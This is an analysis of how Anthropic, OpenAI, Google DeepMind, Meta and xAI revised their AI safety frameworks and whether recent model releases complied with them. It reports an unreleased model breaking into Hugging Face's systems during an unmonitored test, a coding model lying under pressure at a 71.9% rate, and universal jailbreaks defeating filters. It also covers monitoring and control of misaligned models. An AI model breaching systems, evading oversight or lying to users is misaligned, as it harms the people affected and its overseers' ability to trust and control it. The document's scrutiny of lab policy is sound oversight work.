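Version 3.1, of April 2026, clarified that these situations aren't the only ones in which Anthropic might stop. Anthropic now says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, to make its models safer. When it made the edit, Anthropic acknowledged that it had always been free to do so. The sentence corrects a possible misreading, but a violation would be nearly impossible to detect, because outsiders can't tell whether executives strongly considered a pause before deciding against one.

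GovAI finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet the commitments it still makes unconditionally, such as maintaining ASL-3 protections. The policy doesn't cover this case.

### Who could stop a release

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what to do with the model as a result. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The Trust's members hold no shares in Anthropic and elect members of its board.

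The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if the risks that rivals already pose play "a major role" in a decision to move forward. Either could refuse, so this is the closest thing in the new policy to an outside check. But Anthropic doesn't say who decides whether those risks played a major role.

Version 3.2 (29 April 2026) gave the Trust more influence. Until then, Anthropic had to get an external review only for a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model. Now the Trust can request a review of any report, so an external review no longer depends on Anthropic first concluding that its model has crossed the highest threshold. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers, where before it only had to consult the Trust. The Trust also receives regular briefings.

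However, the Trust may ask for a private review, and a critical review doesn't require Anthropic to delay. Mowshowitz sees little reason to rely on the Trust, given its membership and Anthropic's past conduct.

The next revision, version 3.3, changed the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4, of 8 July 2026, kept the two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay but changed who can read the full Risk Reports. In version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance could read them, and Anthropic presented this as a safeguard because employees could object if the public version left out too much. Anthropic now guarantees full access to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version, because, Anthropic says, the company is growing and some of the information is highly sensitive. In exchange, Anthropic newly promises to tell the public about every redaction it makes, though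 often with only a very general reason.

### The case for dropping the pledge

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0. He wasn't working at Anthropic when it first made the commitments. His argument and Anthropic's can be set out in five premises:

1. The danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, and the careful one loses its influence.
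3. A trigger with drastic consequences puts pressure on a company to declare that its model lacks the dangerous ability.
4. One company may be unable to build the safeguards that the most capable models need.
5. The policy always allowed revision.

Therefore, they conclude, Anthropic was right to replace the pledge with goals it can meet, and entitled to do so.

Anthropic's case depends mostly on what would happen if one company paused alone. It argues that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. But no leading developer has tested this prediction with a long pause, and executives have commercial reasons to believe it.

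GovAI suggests that a pause would also have been a credible sign of danger and could have prompted joint action. Anthropic's best reply is that its evidence would probably be too weak to persuade anyone. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies end.

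A company that pauses as soon as it can't rule out danger may therefore pause long before it can convince its rivals or a government. This is a good reason not to expect one pause to set off others, but it doesn't show that going ahead is safe.

The argument about pressure is more troubling because it concerns whether a company interprets its own test results honestly. At the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to conclude that its models had not reached those thresholds. Karnofsky has said that he felt this pressure, although he doesn't believe it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His statement supports a change he wanted, but he was also admitting a weakness that a company would rather not publicize.

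A company that assesses its own models and must pause if they fail is under pressure to pass them. Anthropic could have removed that pressure by dropping the commitment to pause or by having an outside organisation assess the models. It mostly dropped the commitment. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to review its reports in full, and it treats external review as an experiment. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help to create such organisations by committing to work with them.

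The premise about feasibility is only partly supported. To show how hard the higher levels would be, Anthropic quotes RAND's statement that Security Level 5 is "currently not possible". But GovAI says the next step in the old policy was roughly Level 4, and the quotation doesn't show that Level 4 was out of reach. Karnofsky's position also goes beyond feasibility. As Mowshowitz summarises it, he doesn't think that being unable to prevent the theft of its weights should make Anthropic slow down, even for a model that dramatically accelerates AI research.

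GovAI's authors began with a rather negative view of the rewrite but became more positive. They compare three options for a company that can't provide the safeguards it promised. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and invoke the competitor clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer something else in return. They prefer the third option. They say they were less worried than others because they had never thought a pause likely. Their doubts may have been justified, but they also mean that Anthropic had been getting credit for a pledge that informed readers didn't expect it to keep.

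GovAI's main objection is that Anthropic, by its own argument that no developer can act alone, should be pushing harder for regulation that binds all of them. GovAI also thinks Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

### The case that Anthropic broke a promise

Critics point to the text of version 1.0, in which Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause" and made an exception only for an extreme emergency. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the person couldn't have read the policy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said he had meant only that it drew clear lines and had not promised that they would never move.

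Second, the critics say that people relied on the pledge. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, accuses Anthropic and its staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more willing to consider binding ones.

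Mowshowitz also reprints a reply by Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the rewrite. Thomas says Anthropic's early text and many employees' statements presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 reflects. He calls this poor judgement, includes himself among those at fault, and agrees that the policy played some role in recruitment. He rejects the charge about regulation, saying the voluntary commitments were supposed to make binding rules more likely by showing that they worked.

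Thomas's admission is the strongest evidence that people had good reason to believe the pledge, because it comes from someone defending the company. Habryka's account is first-hand, but it describes private conversations.

The evidence that policymakers relied on the pause is weaker. Anthropic says its policy helped inform laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice, and it describes them as requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Lawmakers seem to have adopted the idea of a published framework but not the pause. Neither Mowshowitz nor GovAI cites a policymaker who held back from regulating because of the pledge.

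Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's policy now contains "no commitments, only statements of intent". That overstates what the text says, because Anthropic still writes "we will" about its ASL-3 protections and its Risk Reports, but it is easier to defend as a judgement of how much weight to give those words. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company was "committed" to doing as well as its competitors or better if they all transparently did the right thing. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can withdraw this commitment as it withdrew the last one. He says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period when doing so significantly hurts the company.

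Anthropic's defenders argue that following a bad rule may help nobody, which is a strong answer to the demand that the company keep its word. Many of the critics agree, and don't ask Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz praises the company for announcing the change early instead of waiting until the pledge became inconvenient. These critics still want Anthropic to accept a loss of trust, because it gained from a promise it should not have made.

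Karnofsky worries that if people treat every loosened rule as a betrayal, companies will be afraid to admit mistakes and will keep policies that don't work. But if a company can withdraw a promise without any loss, outsiders have no reason to rely on it. A reasonable middle course is to tie the loss of trust to how firm the company made the promise sound. Anthropic should then lose more trust for withdrawing a pledge it printed in bold type than for missing a goal in its Roadmap.

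### Broken or revised?

The defenders' best argument that Anthropic did not breach its policy is that it had the right to revise it. GovAI adds that the competitor clause had made every commitment conditional in principle. But Anthropic did not use that clause, which would have applied if a rival went ahead without equivalent protections and would have required Anthropic to lobby for regulation. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead with weak safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It removed the pause pledge because it thought that situation was likely to arise. Its justification therefore has to come from its general right to amend the policy.

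A company can use that power within its own rules and still take away something people relied on. Suppose a shop sells bicycles with free repairs for life, under terms that let it change any offer. A customer pays extra because of the repairs, but the shop ends them a year later, before anything has broken. The shop has followed its terms, but the customer has lost something he paid for. His complaint is stronger if the sales staff told him that the offer would never change.

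Anthropic revised its pause commitment before the commitment applied, so the company stayed within its written rules. But it also withdrew an assurance that it had encouraged people to rely on, and following the written rules doesn't answer the complaint about trust.

| Commitment | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (versions 1.0 to 2.2) | Revised before it applied | No public evidence shows that a model had reached a threshold whose safeguards Anthropic lacked |
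| Maintain ASL-3 protections | Cannot be judged from public records | Anthropic publishes descriptions, but outsiders can't inspect its security |
| Delay when clearly ahead, or when all relevant rivals are careful | Cannot be judged from public records | The answer depends on unreleased models and on what Anthropic knows about its rivals |

The verdict on the pause would change to "broken" if internal records showed that a model had reached such a threshold before 24 February 2026. Anthropic says it restructured the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Thomas recalls that staff could follow early discussions of a similar policy from January 2025, which gives that claim some support. Anthropic therefore probably didn't write version 3.0 in response to a single alarming test.

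The same timing strengthens the complaint about trust. In May 2025, four months after those discussions began, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy, which it still described to the public as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Employees could know the company might replace this commitment, but outsiders had only the published text.

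## Revisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause that let it lower its safeguards if a rival had weaker ones. Six months later OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework. The same revision changed which dangers the company tracks and how it decides a model is safe enough to release. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have rewritten their rules too. Most of these rewrites made some rules stricter and others weaker, and OpenAI's changelog leaves out some of the changes that weakened its framework.

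### OpenAI drops its grades

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out a plan to grade each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each model would get two grades per category, one without safeguards and one with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its grades with safeguards were all medium or below, and could develop it further only if they were all high or below.

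Version 2, published in April 2025, drops the second grade. In the changelog, OpenAI calls repeating the ability tests on the protected model a "flawed approach". It doesn't explain the flaw, but one problem is that a model that refuses every question in a biology test gets a low grade, even though anyone who tricks it into answering can use its full ability. OpenAI now measures ability on a version that almost never refuses, and assesses each safeguard separately. Its Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

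This is probably a better way to find out whether a model is safe, but it gives outsiders a less definite standard to hold OpenAI to. Releasing a model whose second grade was "high" would plainly have broken the 2023 rule, whereas outsiders cannot say as confidently that a risk was not sufficiently minimised.

OpenAI also removed the low and medium grades, saying they had played no operational part in its work. That explanation is odd for medium, which was the highest grade at which OpenAI could release a model.

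### Thresholds that moved in both directions

OpenAI kept two thresholds, High and Critical, and reworded both. In biology, the 2023 version treated a model as Critical if it could help anyone, trained or not, create a known threat. Version 2 does not list this capability under Critical. A model that could guide a complete beginner to a known biological weapon would have faced limits on its development under the 2023 version. It now counts only as High, which mainly limits its release.

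OpenAI also narrowed the High threshold. In 2023, a model reached High if it could enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, even a weak one, which OpenAI regarded as an early sign of more serious threats. In version 2, new kinds of threat count only at the Critical threshold, and only if they are highly dangerous or the model can produce them without human help. The changelog mentions neither edit.

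One change to OpenAI's biology threshold makes it stricter. OpenAI now compares the help a model gives novices against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Anthropic also adopted a fixed baseline for novel weapons in 2026.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI made Critical easier to reach. The 2023 definition included a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Version 2 requires this only "in many hardened real-world critical systems". (A second route to Critical, devising and carrying out new attack strategies from a broad goal, stayed the same.)

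This edit may have affected how OpenAI rated its model Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated the model as Critical because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short because many systems are not all systems, though Astra might still have qualified by the second route.

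### The removal of persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI set its High threshold for persuasion at a model as effective as a "country-wide change agent", able to dramatically affect elections. The Critical threshold was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI called such a model "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

It even used persuasion for one of its two worked examples. In that example, a newly trained model reaches High risk. OpenAI delays the release until safeguards lower the risk to Medium, and it protects the model from theft by, for example, foreign disinformation groups.

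Version 2 has no persuasion threshold. OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not say which one it failed. It added that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It said it would rely on its usage rules, which ban political campaigning and lobbying, and on its investigations of influence operations.

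The case for removing persuasion is strongest on the last criterion, because propaganda usually works slowly and other people have time to answer it. But that reasoning applies much better to the old High threshold than to the old Critical one, since a model that can persuade almost anyone to do almost anything could also quickly persuade a guard to open a door. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He grants that persuasion needs a response from society, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from preparing for a model at its own former Critical level.

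OpenAI could have taken the milder step of moving persuasion to its new list of "Research Categories", as it did with nuclear and radiological dangers. It has no thresholds for these categories but promises to develop tests and study how harm could happen. The list does include some of what the 2023 version counted as persuasion. OpenAI now mentions deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under research categories about undermining safeguards and acting without direction.

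Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported in their headline that OpenAI no longer sees mass manipulation as a critical risk. This describes the framework fairly, though OpenAI still forbids some of the uses involved. The old threshold could have prevented a model's release, while a ban on campaigning restricts customers after the release. OpenAI already had rules against political manipulation, so it removed one protection without adding another.

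No model is publicly known to have reached High for persuasion before April 2025. The threshold was therefore "revised before it applied".

### Splitting up autonomy

The 2023 model autonomy category combined several dangers. A model was Critical if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with little instruction, escape despite current security, or do AI research entirely by itself.

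OpenAI kept only the research part as a tracked danger, under the name AI self-improvement. A model now reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of four weeks, which implies that the same progress took 20 weeks in 2024.

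The new threshold is harder to reach than the old one. OpenAI's 2023 example of fully autonomous research was a model that finds and confirms a way to halve the computing power needed for a result. A model could do that once without coming close to a sustained fivefold speed-up.

OpenAI has also weakened the response it requires at High. In 2023, its rules barred the release of any model still graded high in any category after safeguards. For self-improvement, its list of safeguards at High now contains only security controls, although under its general rule OpenAI must still sufficiently minimise the associated risk before release.

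OpenAI moved the ability to survive and replicate to its research list, saying it doesn't yet understand the dangers there well enough to track them formally. That may be true, but it wrote a threshold for them in 2023 and could have kept an imperfect one while working on a better one. Its listed response to replication is now to make it a tracked category, so someone would have to write a new threshold before the ability could trigger a halt.

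### Misaligned models inside the company

Version 2 is clearly stricter about models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In 2023 OpenAI covered this in one sentence calling for dependable evidence that a Critical model would not begin a critically dangerous task unless told to.

Under version 2, a model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it at large scale internally. OpenAI reasons that a model able to break through monitoring and containment could undermine the company's control of every other risk. A rule that applied only at public release would come too late, since such a model may already be running on the company's own computers.

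*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, calls the new text much better than the old sentence but still underspecified, because OpenAI generally doesn't say how sure it must be that a safeguard works. The framework requires safeguards but lets OpenAI choose them. It lists measures the company might use, such as human approval of an agent's actions or logs that nobody can edit, but warns readers not to treat the list as definitive.

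### The competitor clause and the people who apply it

Under version 2, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a category if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that category without comparable safeguards. The 2023 version had no such clause. The reduction requires rigorous confirmation, no meaningful increase in overall risk, public acknowledgement, and safeguards that remain stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI must also share information to support its claim that its safeguards are stronger.

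These conditions are demanding, but rivals' conduct can also influence OpenAI's decisions through its Safety Advisory Group. When the group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from rival models that have crossed the same thresholds.

If a rival released a model that helps novices make biological weapons, with filters that anyone can get around, the group might conclude that OpenAI's own model now adds little danger and accept lighter safeguards as sufficient. The text does not clearly prevent this, and OpenAI would have no duty to announce the decision unless it regarded it as a use of the clause.

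The final decision belongs to the chief executive, or someone he designates, in both versions. The Safety Advisory Group can't block him, but the board can reverse his decision. OpenAI did weaken some of the surrounding checks:

- **Reports.** In 2023 the company's Preparedness team had to send a monthly report to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. Version 2 has no monthly report, though the board's safety committee can demand information.
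- **Appointments.** The leadership no longer has to consult the board about who sits on the advisory group.
- **Audits.** OpenAI had promised that qualified outsiders would audit its test results. It now promises independent testing only if it thinks a release warrants it and such testing is available and feasible.
- **Timing of tests.** The old version required new tests whenever effective computing power more than doubled. The new one requires them before release, and during development only if OpenAI's forecasts justify it.
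- **Staff access.** In 2023 reports and decisions under the framework were to be visible inside the company, with redactions where needed. Under version 2 employees can request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendations.

In return, OpenAI newly undertook to publish its test results and its reasons for major releases.

Version 2 doesn't mention the Preparedness team. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Disbanding it would have left nobody to perform several duties in the 2023 text, but would not break version 2 as long as someone carried out the tests.

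### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The company had just found that Astra might be Critical, and during a test in July another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios also says that most of the framework dates from 2023, but this understates how much OpenAI changed in version 2.

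OpenAI itself was vaguer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised only that "we will evolve our Preparedness Framework". But it had already begun to require monitoring when models at least as capable as its model Sol were trained by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful behaviour) or tested with tools. For Astra, it required monitoring of all use with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

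These rules cover a gap in version 2, which requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use but doesn't clearly require them during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated it.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework. When it rated Astra on 1 September, it linked to its April 2025 update as the framework in force. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The practices include safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to continue. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce documentation of this kind before continuing any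 frontier reinforcement learning run, though it calls full safety cases an aspiration.

By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. In the same post it wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This is weaker than Version 2, under which the group reviews every release the framework covers. A blog post doesn't amend a policy, but readers may want to check whether the eventual rewrite adopts the word "may".

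OpenAI currently seems to follow stricter rules than it has written down. That is better than the reverse, but if it relaxed an unwritten rule, outsiders could not see the change by comparing old and new versions of its policy.

### Google DeepMind adds what OpenAI removed

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It set "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, for autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and AI research. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. If a model came close to a level before the protections were ready, the company would put it on hold or take other steps to keep it from reaching that level unprotected.

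In the second version, from February 2025, the company replaced the test schedule with an intention to test regularly, and wrote that its response to a worrying result might include a hold. It also added a requirement that an internal governance body find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that had reached a critical level for misuse. It recommended a security level for each threshold and began to address models that might deceive their developers.

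Google DeepMind added its competitor clause in the same version. The company argued that some protections do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. The clause is looser than OpenAI's because Google DeepMind doesn't have to confirm what a rival did, keep stronger protections than the rival or disclose its decision.

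The company's promise about governments became slightly firmer in 2025. In 2024 it was only exploring whether to alert outside bodies when a model reached a test threshold. The February 2025 version introduced the aim, quoted earlier, of informing the appropriate authorities about some dangerous models that had reached a critical level. The information might include test results and plans for protection, but the wording still allows the company not to share anything.

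The third version, published in September 2025, added a critical level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. Google DeepMind's decision weakens the argument that persuasion has no place in a framework about severe harm, though it doesn't show that the danger is easy to measure. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

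### Meta and xAI

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Its critical threshold depended on whether a model would *uniquely* enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached this threshold if it couldn't reduce the risk, and would not release a model at the high threshold.

That word has much the same effect as a competitor clause. If a rival had already released a model that gave attackers the same help, Meta's model would no longer be unique, and Meta could conclude that it fell below the threshold. Meta would not have to lower any safeguard or announce an exception. Meta has since issued a successor to this framework, so these 2025 terms may no longer be current.

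xAI began with the least. Its draft of February 2025 applied to unspecified future models and not to those it was then developing. The company promised a revised version within three months, but published it only in August. That version did contain numerical conditions for release, including the lenient limit on dishonest answers. A late rule with a number in it is still more useful to outsiders than a draft that covers no existing model.

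| Company and versions | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | A judgement about safeguards replaces the second grade | Different in kind |
| | Helping untrained people make known biological threats drops from Critical to High | Looser |
| | Critical in cybersecurity no longer requires exploits for all software | Tighter |
| | Persuasion loses its thresholds | Looser |
| | Self-replication loses its threshold | Looser |
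| | Large-scale internal use requires safeguards against misalignment at High in cybersecurity | Tighter |
| | OpenAI may lower safeguards because of a rival | Looser |
| | OpenAI promises to publish test results and reasons for major releases | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 to February 2025 | Regular tests replace a fixed schedule | Looser |
| | The company aims to inform governments of some unmitigated risks | Tighter |
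| | Adoption of protections may depend on other developers | Looser |
| Google DeepMind, February to September 2025 | Harmful manipulation gets a threshold | Tighter |
| | Safety reviews cover some internal use | Tighter |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Numerical release conditions replace a draft for future models | Tighter |

### Halts that depend on rivals

At least four of the five companies, counting Anthropic, have published rules under which a rival's behaviour could affect whether they stop. Only Anthropic makes its promise to delay depend directly on competitors. OpenAI's clause works indirectly, since OpenAI could end a halt sooner if it lowered the safeguards it requires at Critical. Google DeepMind could decline to adopt a protection that others lack. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a rival's release could keep a model below the threshold.

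No company is publicly known to have invoked such a clause. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge without invoking its own clause. In September 2026, OpenAI instead paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI acknowledged a competitive disadvantage and now wants common standards so that careful developers don't fall behind.

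OpenAI promised to announce any formal use of its clause, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it hasn't used it. Google DeepMind and Meta made no such promise, so the lack of announcements is much weaker evidence about them. It also doesn't rule out that OpenAI's advisory group has at some point accepted lighter safeguards because a rival's model had already raised the baseline risk.

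## Model releases compared with the companies' own rules

Between August 2025 and September 2026, the Midas Project, the group behind Watchtower, publicly accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking their own published rules when releasing models. It made these accusations in four cases, and other critics agreed with it in some of them. The companies' own documents support some of the accusations much better than others.

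### GPT-5.3-Codex and safeguards against misalignment

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, including security controls, protection against misuse and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Ailabwatch pointed out in 2025 that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards of this kind.

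OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI released that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did this as a precaution. It wasn't certain that the model had reached the High threshold, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed all three tests that the company uses as warning signs.

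OpenAI also used the model internally but checked its activity only afterwards. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring doesn't prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", which describes how well the company's safeguards work.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's accusation that OpenAI had deployed the model without the required misalignment safeguards. The rule covers large-scale use inside OpenAI, not public release. OpenAI hasn't said how many staff used the model, but it describes its monitoring of internal Codex use as "large-scale", so the rule probably applied.

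OpenAI replied that the rule did not apply. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that its own experts agreed.

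Four passages in the framework bear on whether OpenAI's reading is right.

| Passage | What OpenAI wrote | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | Requires misalignment safeguards and doesn't mention autonomy | The critics' |
| Risks of High cyber capability | Describes the danger from a model that evades controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
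| Possible responses to long-range autonomy | Require a misalignment safeguards report if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Mostly the critics' |
| Arguments that a safeguards report can make | Includes "Lack of Autonomous Capability" | The critics' |

The condition OpenAI relies on comes from the table itself, where the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the same row as the requirement. The misalignment safeguards also clearly address the danger described in that row. That danger is smaller if a model can't act alone for long, so OpenAI can reasonably say that it had no need to protect against it.

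But the third passage already covers autonomous models that reach High in any category. If the cybersecurity requirement also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little. OpenAI could answer that the third passage lists only "potential" responses, while the cybersecurity row contains a firm requirement.

The last passage is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It allows OpenAI to argue in a safeguards report that a model is too limited to cause severe harm by itself. OpenAI instead used that argument to explain why it didn't need the safeguards. If it had made the argument in a report, it would have had to detail how well its safeguards worked, assess the remaining risk, and submit all this to its Safety Advisory Group.

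There would also have been little evidence for such a report. OpenAI admits that it has no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy. On its reading, a required safeguard therefore depends on an ability that the company has no settled way to recognise. Mowshowitz had objected in 2025 when OpenAI moved long-range autonomy to its research categories.

The system card also contains some evidence of sustained independent work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This falls well short of carrying out an attack without direction, but it is a reason for caution. OpenAI treated the model's hacking ability as High because it couldn't rule out that level, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

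Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher says that Mowshowitz and former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

The critics' interpretation of the rule is better, and under it OpenAI broke the rule. But the text supports OpenAI's interpretation enough that it is fairer to say OpenAI reinterpreted the rule. The timing counts against OpenAI, because it announced its interpretation after seeing the test results, in the system card for the model that benefited.

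OpenAI did put safeguards against misuse in place, but these attracted less attention. Testers working for the company spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that fully defeated a central filter. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI still judged the risk "sufficiently minimized", mainly because such jailbreaks are hard to find and it watches for users who succeed. The institute's result makes the first reason less convincing, but the framework sets no pass mark for these safeguards, so the result doesn't prove OpenAI's judgement wrong.

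### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the promise to test again

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before it answers. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google did not publish new risk tests with the update.

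The Midas Project accused Google of relying on tests of an older model when it updated Deep Think. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The group inferred that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would mean users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

Google's spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. This account comes from Gallagher, who is on the accusing side, and the inference about the new model is based on the timing of the two releases.

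The update probably triggered Google's promise. Google could object that the two scores aren't directly comparable, since a model usually does better on puzzles if it can reason for longer. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline, because it would show what the update itself changed. The promise, as quoted, refers to performance in general, so it doesn't depend on whether skill at abstract puzzles is dangerous, which Google could dispute. This broad wording makes sense because a company can't know whether a much better reasoner has also become better at planning a cyberattack until it tests for that.

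Even if the promise applied, Google may have kept it. In the quoted words, Google promised to test but not to publish the results, so the lack of published results doesn't show that it failed to test. Google kept the promise if it ran the additional evaluations before the launch and they covered the dangers in its framework. The spokesperson's answers don't establish either point because they include no dates, results or description of the tests.

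The two answers are also slightly hard to reconcile. If the old tests fully covered the updated mode, Google didn't need new ones, though a careful company might have run them anyway. The first answer was wrong if Deep Think was running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Public records are not enough to judge whether Google broke its promise. Its behaviour gives some grounds for suspicion, but the evidence that it did is much weaker than the gap between the two scores suggests.

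### xAI and the limit on lying

xAI (2025) set a limit in the Risk Management Framework it published on 20 August 2025. Its condition for deploying a system is "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The framework presents this as a limit on a tendency that could make it harder for people to control an AI system.

The MASK test distinguishes lying from being wrong. The testers first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. Suppose a model answers a neutral question by saying that a toy failed its safety test. The testers then tell it to act as the manufacturer's press officer and answer a reporter's question about the toy. If the model now says the toy passed, it has lied. It would not be lying if it had mistakenly believed all along that the toy passed. According to Scale AI, a data company that worked on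 the test, some prompts tell the model outright to contradict its beliefs, while others apply subtler pressure.

xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, within about a week of publishing the limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, gives the result as "MASK dishonesty rate 71.9". The figure therefore measures lies. It is the percentage of questions on which the model had a consistent belief and explicitly contradicted it. xAI ran this test on the final version of the model, so the company can't explain the result by saying that it improved the model before release.

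The Midas Project accused xAI of ignoring its own threshold. Another critic made the same accusation in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* and added that xAI had not directly acknowledged a violation.

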